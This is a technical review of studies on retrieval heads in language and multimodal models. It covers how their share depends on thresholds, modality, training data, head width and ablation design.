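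*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* varies the form of the evidence. The researchers insert a six-digit number into a long video, either as speech or as a banner shown for one second. They keep the background video, the answer, its position and the question ("What is the secret number?") the same in both versions. They score heads by attention from the question to the evidence, minus the attention under an uninformative question.

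In the eight models that accept both sound and video, the lists of the top 5% of heads for speech and for banners share 69% to 83% of their heads. Random lists would share fewer than three heads. The Spearman correlation between speech and banner scores over all heads is 0.88 to 0.92. The agreement holds when the researchers leave out any one of the three combinations of video and number.

This is close to a best case for agreement, because the question and the target string of digits stay the same. The correlation drops when the researchers compare spoken digits with evidence in natural images. They conclude that the kind of information matters more than whether it is presented as audio or images. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the kind of information, because the image test also changes the question and the surrounding material.

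The overlap again depends on the cutoff. In every model, speech and banners share at least 69% of the top 5% of heads. Of the top 20 heads, they share 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but only 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B.

Disabling the heads confirms that these models rely on them. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, disabling the top 5% reduces the share of exact answers about spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero. Disabling equally many random heads from the same layers leaves it at 96.9%.

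The researchers then disable only the heads that appear in both top-20 lists, which make up less than 2% of each model's heads, and test the models on eight other tasks. For comparison, they disable the same number of heads found with natural-image retrieval. The table shows how many more percentage points performance drops than when they disable random heads in the same layers.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: shared heads | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: image heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: shared heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: image heads |
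|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) | 5.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Visual perception (CV-Bench) | 16.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 22.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMMU) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

Disabling the shared heads hurts performance more than disabling the image heads in 15 of 16 cases (eight tasks on each of two models). In eight cases, it also hurts performance more than disabling random heads by a statistically significant margin. Heads that appear on two lists may therefore be more generally useful than heads that appear on one. But the image heads differ from the shared heads in other ways too, so a more direct test would disable heads found only with speech or only with banners.

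### Artificial and real training data

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) study whether artificial training data produce the same retrieval heads as real data. They extend the context windows of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training only the attention heads. The tasks are answering a question from one paragraph among many, combining three facts, and finding the documents that support a claim. The artificial data for each task range from realistic paragraphs written by a language model to lists of random four-character strings.

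The retrieval heads that emerge from artificial data overlap strongly with those from real data. Less effective artificial data tend to produce fewer retrieval heads, and models that recover more of the real-data heads perform better. Zhao and colleagues use "recall" for the share of real-data heads that a model recovers. If real data produce 50 retrieval heads and an artificial set produces 30 of them, recall is 60%.

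Zhao and colleagues also compare the scores themselves using cosine similarity, which, unlike Spearman correlation, gives little weight to the many heads whose scores are near zero. This similarity also correlates strongly with performance.

The overlap is less surprising because every version starts from the same model and inherits many of its retrieval heads, which mostly survive fine-tuning. Each dataset also trains a separate copy of the model, so the weights differ as well as the data. The link between recall and performance is more informative than the overlap, since inheritance alone would not make some datasets work better than others.

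However, having the right heads is not enough for good performance. Artificial data trained many of them, but less effectively than real data did. On the task with one relevant paragraph, Llama scored at most 0.49 after training on artificial data and 0.83 after training on real data. When Zhao and colleagues patched the heads common to a weak and a strong model, the weak model improved.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that copy-paste heads carry over poorly between domains. Their reading is compatible with the strong overlap if heads carry over well between versions of one task but less well between different tasks.

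### Pairs without a direct comparison

The table below lists important pairs for which no published overlap or correlation has turned up.

| Scores | Closest available evidence |
|---|---|
| Gate values and copy-paste scores | None found |
| Gate values and induction scores | *DuoAttention* compares accuracy with attention profiling, not the lists of heads |
| Copy-paste and induction scores | The correlation between induction and question attention |
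| Copy-paste scores and logit contribution | Both favor late layers in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, but copy-paste heads also appear earlier |

An induction head can pass the copy-paste test, but nobody seems to have published how many copy-paste heads also have high induction scores. This gap matters most for interpreting Wu and colleagues' results. The Qwen result above suggests that the proportion could vary a lot between models.

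Each of Llama-3-8B's 256 gates covers a KV head shared by four query heads, so gates can't be compared directly with scores for individual query heads. One could count a KV head as selected if any of its four query heads is on the other method's list, or average the four scores. The first rule favors groups with one outstanding head, while the second favors groups whose heads all score moderately well.

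The cutoff would also have to be stricter than the one that works best for saving memory. *DuoAttention* keeps half of Llama-3-8B's KV heads, so on average half the KV heads in a random list would be in that set. Keeping only 32 of the 256 would lower that share to an eighth. Chance overlap is a bigger problem in small models. Shen and colleagues rank 12 KV heads by gate value, and two random sets of three from those 12 would share 0.75 heads on average. All three would match by chance once in 220 tries, so a convincing comparison needs a larger model or several small ones.

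## How many heads qualify, and whether it is under 5%

Wu and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that fewer than 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads, and they kept the claim in the published abstract. The percentage depends on the threshold for counting a head as a retrieval head, which the abstract doesn't give.

### Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to zero

In a preprint caption, Wu and colleagues report that "less than 5%" of heads have a copy-paste score above 0.5. Their working threshold is 0.1, and in the text they describe the share of heads that pass it as "about 5%". The measured share is about 3% to 6%, so it exceeds 5% in at least one model. Another 25% to 52% of heads score between 0 and 0.1, and roughly 45% to 73% score zero.

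In the published version, Wu and colleagues correct the share of heads that score above 0.5 to between 0.1% and 0.8%. The new caption confusingly gives this share as "(2.6 + 0.6)%" for Llama-2-7B-80K. In the released scores, six of the model's 1,024 heads, or 0.6%, score above 0.5, so the other 2.6% are presumably the heads between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Copy-paste score | All models tested | Llama-2-7B-80K |
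|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.1–0.8% | 6 heads (0.6%) |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% | About 33 heads (3.2%) |
| Above 0 | 27–55% | About 300 heads (30%) |

In this model, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the count more than fivefold, and lowering it from 0.1 to just above zero increases it about ninefold.

A threshold just above zero would be too lenient. With a ten-token needle, 600 runs give each head about 6,000 chances to copy a token, so one accidental match would give it a score of 0.0002. In the published paper, Wu and colleagues justify 0.1 as the minimum activity for a head that specializes in retrieval. This convention is reasonable, but it means the 5% figure depends partly on where the threshold is set.

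They also caution that the share may be low because the needle test is almost entirely retrieval, and that tasks that draw more on knowledge and reasoning may involve more heads. The preprint doesn't include this caution.

### What a threshold of 0.01 does

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.01 and attributed it to Wu and colleagues, whose threshold is 0.1. They ran needle tests in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. The averages in the table are calculated from their counts of heads that pass in one, two, three, four or five languages.

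| Model | Heads | Pass in any language | Average per language | Pass in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 183 (18%) | 134 (13%) | 84 (8%) |
| Phi-3.5 | 1,024 | 212 (21%) | 139 (14%) | 88 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 203 (26%) | 160 (20%) | 117 (15%) |

Even the heads that pass in every language make up more than 5% of each model, so pooling five languages raises the totals but isn't the main reason they are so high.

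Ma and Okazaki found 40 heads scoring above 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 3.9%. If the count rises smoothly from 40 heads at 0.1 to 134 at 0.01, it reaches 5% of heads at a threshold of about 0.06. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different needle tests. Still, 79 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads (6.9%) passed the threshold of 0.05 that Ma and Okazaki used for that model.

Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that retrieve across languages. In their test, the needle is in one language and the answer in another, and a head scores when it attends most to a needle word whose translation the model is writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, 3% to 8% of heads scored above 0.1, so these heads are about as rare as copying heads, but they are often different heads. For English, the top 50 heads of each kind have 26 in common, so counting both kinds raises the total from 50 to 74, or 9.4% of the model's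 heads.

### Heads that copy at one step and heads that ever copy

A score averaged over 600 runs also doesn't show how many heads are copying at any moment. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies the copy test separately to each token the model writes. The needle is "The magic word is" followed by a random hexadecimal identifier, which the model can't have seen in training.

| Model | Heads | Copying at an average step | Copying at least once |
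|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 (1.3%) | 238 (23%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 (1.4%) | 149 (22%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 (1.8%) | 415 (36%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 (0.4%) | 172 (11%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 (0.8%) | 176 (23%) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of copying heads averages 13 but varies widely, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The heads on the list also change from one token to the next, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.28, so about 6 of 13 heads carry over. A small network given only the model's final hidden state could predict fairly accurately which heads were copying, so the changes aren't random.

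The last column counts every head with at least one match, so it resembles the share of heads that score above zero in Wu and colleagues' test. Some of those matches are probably coincidental, because short strings of hexadecimal digits often repeat within an identifier.

The researchers then compared the heads copying at each step with a fixed list of the heads that copy most often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jaccard similarity was 0.35 for the top 20, 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. They conclude that even a long fixed list leaves out most of the copying heads.

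The reported numbers support the opposite conclusion. Two lists together contain at least as many distinct heads as the longer list, so with a fixed list of 100, the average number of shared heads is at least 100 times the average similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 100 therefore includes an average of at least 12.4 of the 13.0 copying heads, or 95%. In the other four models, it includes at least 89%. The similarity falls only because the fixed list gets longer.

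In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 heads copy at least once, but those outside the top 100 do at most 5% of the copying. A list of the top 100, about a tenth of the model's heads, is therefore nearly complete for this task. A list of 20 is too short, since the same calculation guarantees only 7 of the 13.

### Disabling the heads that are about to copy

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* also tests whether the heads copying at a given step matter more than those on the fixed list. At each step, the researchers run the model once, note which heads copy, discard the token and rerun the step with those heads masked. The masked Llama-3.1-8B failed at almost every text length and needle depth. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list, or at random, caused failures in only some settings.

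This is good evidence that the model relies on whichever heads are copying at each step, but the comparison with the fixed list is uneven. The first run reveals which heads are about to copy the right token, while a fixed list of about 13 heads can't include every head that copies at some point in the identifier. Masking a new set of heads at each token also gives the model many chances to fail, because a single wrong character makes the whole answer wrong.

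In another experiment, on texts of 5,000 tokens, the researchers masked some of the copying heads at each step and checked which other heads started to copy in their place. When they masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed top 20 started copying. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time they had masked 20, and they conclude that the fixed heads can't replace the masked ones.

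The 4.5 to 7 figure comes from the step with the most replacements in each run, so replacement is weaker at a typical step. Fewer than 20 heads copy during most steps, so masking 20 removes nearly all the copying, and we can learn little from the model's failure about whether particular heads are replaceable.

The researchers repeated the analysis on HotpotQA with a broader score. It measures the share of a head's attention that goes to the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and recent tokens. The heads again changed from step to step. The researchers also used five heads to choose which parts of the text Llama-3.1-8B could read. The model gave an exactly correct answer to 45.6% of questions when a trained predictor chose the heads at each step, and to 39.8% with five fixed heads. With ten heads, these figures fell to 28.6% and 28.0%, about the same as with ten random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B,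 five fixed heads did better than five predicted ones. The best number of heads for choosing text can therefore be far smaller than the number that retrieve.

### Why gates keep a quarter or a half of the heads

*DuoAttention* keeps much larger shares of KV heads, 25% in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. These shares are memory budgets, like the 15% in *RazorAttention*, and can include heads that need distant context without copying from it.

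Grouped-query attention accounts for some of the difference in Llama-3-8B, where four query heads share each KV head. Suppose 5% of query heads need distant context and are scattered at random. The chance that a group of four contains none of them is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 19% of KV heads would have to keep their full cache.

Arranging the heads differently could not raise this share much further. With four query heads per group, 5% of query heads can occupy at most 20% of the groups. If the qualifying heads were scattered randomly, about 16% of query heads would have to qualify for half the groups to contain at least one. Grouping also can't explain the 25% in Llama-2-7B, which has no groups.

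The budgets are probably not larger than general long-context tasks require. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B lost about a fifth of its LongBench score when 64 of its 256 KV heads kept the full context and the others kept 1,024 tokens. Even if no two shared a KV head, 5% of the query heads would occupy only 51 KV heads. The model therefore seems to use distant context in many heads that would fail a copy test, unless the gates ranked the heads badly.

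### Shares that researchers fix in advance

Other percentages in this literature come from ranking the heads and keeping a chosen number of them. The top 16 question-attention heads make up 1.6% of Llama-3.1-8B, and the eight heads in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* make up 0.8%. Choosing eight has some empirical support, because document-ranking accuracy peaks within the top ten heads and declines as more are added. But a head that adds noise to a document ranking may still help the model answer a question, so the peak doesn't show how many heads retrieve.

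*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* selects the top 5% of heads, citing Wu and colleagues for the figure, and *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* uses the same cutoff. Both lists contain 5% of the heads by construction, so they can't confirm the original claim that under 5% qualify.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* checks its 5% cutoff by masking different numbers of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. With the top 1% masked, the model could still retrieve a good deal. With the top 10% masked, it often repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space, a sign of more general damage. The 5% cutoff therefore suits this ablation, but it doesn't mark a boundary between two kinds of heads.

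According to the abstract, masking the top 5% of heads lowered performance on two long-document tasks by 42.5 and 62.3 points. But the experiment masked every head in the top 5% for at least one of four detection tasks, which could be anywhere from 5% to 20% of the model's heads, depending on how much the four lists overlap. Masking random heads lowered the scores by 16.0 and 18.6 points.

Input length also changes which heads qualify. Across six models, only 60% of the top 5% of heads for finding images in 8,000-token inputs are also in the top 5% at 128,000 tokens. The two lists together cover 7% of the heads.

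### Counting without a threshold

One alternative is to ask how concentrated the scores are. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* reports the smallest share of heads that holds half of the total score. After subtracting the attention under an empty question and setting negative scores to zero, the researchers sort the heads from the highest score, s₁, to the lowest, s_N. The measure is

ρ = k / N, where k is the smallest number for which s₁ + … + s_k ≥ ½ · (s₁ + … + s_N)

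Suppose ten heads score 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. The scores sum to 1, and the first two heads account for 0.60 of that, so ρ is 20%. If a longer text halves every score, ρ stays at 20%, while the number of heads scoring at least 0.1 falls from four to two. This makes ρ useful for attention scores, which tend to shrink as texts get longer.

Across six vision-language models and four tasks, ρ ranged from 4.4% to 10.2%. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* reports ρ below 10% in its eight audio-visual models.

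If the scores were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, about 12% of the heads would still hold half of the positive total. A value of 4.4% therefore shows real concentration, whereas 10.2% is close to what noise alone would give. In a case like the second, only masking the top heads can show that they matter. The threshold of half is also arbitrary, and a threshold of 80% would include more heads.

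### Wider heads and the choice of denominator

The share of heads that qualify also depends on how many heads the model has. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (October 2026) compared 0.6-billion-parameter models with narrow and wide heads. Roughly the same number of heads scored at least 0.1 in each, but the models with wider heads had fewer heads in total, so the share rose sharply with width.

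Only a quarter of the layers in these models have full attention. The heads in the other layers attend to just the latest 512 tokens, so the researchers leave them out of the count. Each design has 72 of these short-range heads, and including them in the total changes the percentage that qualifies.

| Numbers per head | Retrieval heads | Share of full-attention heads | Share of all heads | Long-context score (RULER) |
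|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.0 of 96 | 7.3% | 4.2% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 8.3 of 48 | 17.4% | 6.9% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 6.3 of 24 | 26.4% | 6.6% | 41.2 |

The same seven heads are 4.2% of all heads but 7.3% of the heads that could reach a distant needle, so whether they fall under 5% depends on which total is used.

The share of full-attention heads that are retrieval heads differs more with width than between training runs. Individual runs of the widest design had four to nine retrieval heads, or 17% to 38%, while runs of the narrowest design had six to nine, or 6% to 9.4%. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although the researchers trained only one of each design.

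Because the total attention width is the same in all three designs, a larger share of retrieval heads also means that more of the attention parameters belong to them. The researchers suggest this may help explain why the wide designs score higher. In another experiment, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3, which suggests that the width of the queries and keys matters more.

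Wu and colleagues found that the share of retrieval heads stayed near 5% in models of very different sizes. But their models all have a head dimension of 128, so their comparison could not show whether head dimension affects the share.

The denominator matters for fixed shares too. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* selects the top 5% of heads in Gemma3-12B, which is 39 of 768, but takes them only from layers with global attention. Those layers are one in six and have 128 heads in total, so the selection includes 30% of the eligible heads.

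### Which versions of the claim hold

| Version of the claim | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of heads copy more than half of the needle on average | 0.1–0.8% | Yes |
| Under 5% of heads copy at an average step | 0.4–1.8% in five models | Yes |
| Under 5% of heads score above 0.1 on the copy test | 3–6% | Only in some models; "about 5%" is fairer |
| Under 5% of heads ever copy from the needle | 11–36% in one study, 27–55% in another | No |
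| The share is about the same in every design | 7–26% of full-attention heads, depending on width | No |
| Under 5% of heads need the distant context | Accuracy drops with far more heads kept | Probably not |

The evidence for the last row is the least direct, because no experiment in this literature seems to keep the full context only for heads that pass the copy test. Wu and colleagues found that disabling about 5% of heads ruins needle retrieval, which shows that the model needs those heads but not that it could manage without distant context in the rest. In the closest test, Tang and colleagues selected heads by induction and echo scores instead. When only 6% of heads kept a full cache, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored well below its normal result on the needle test.
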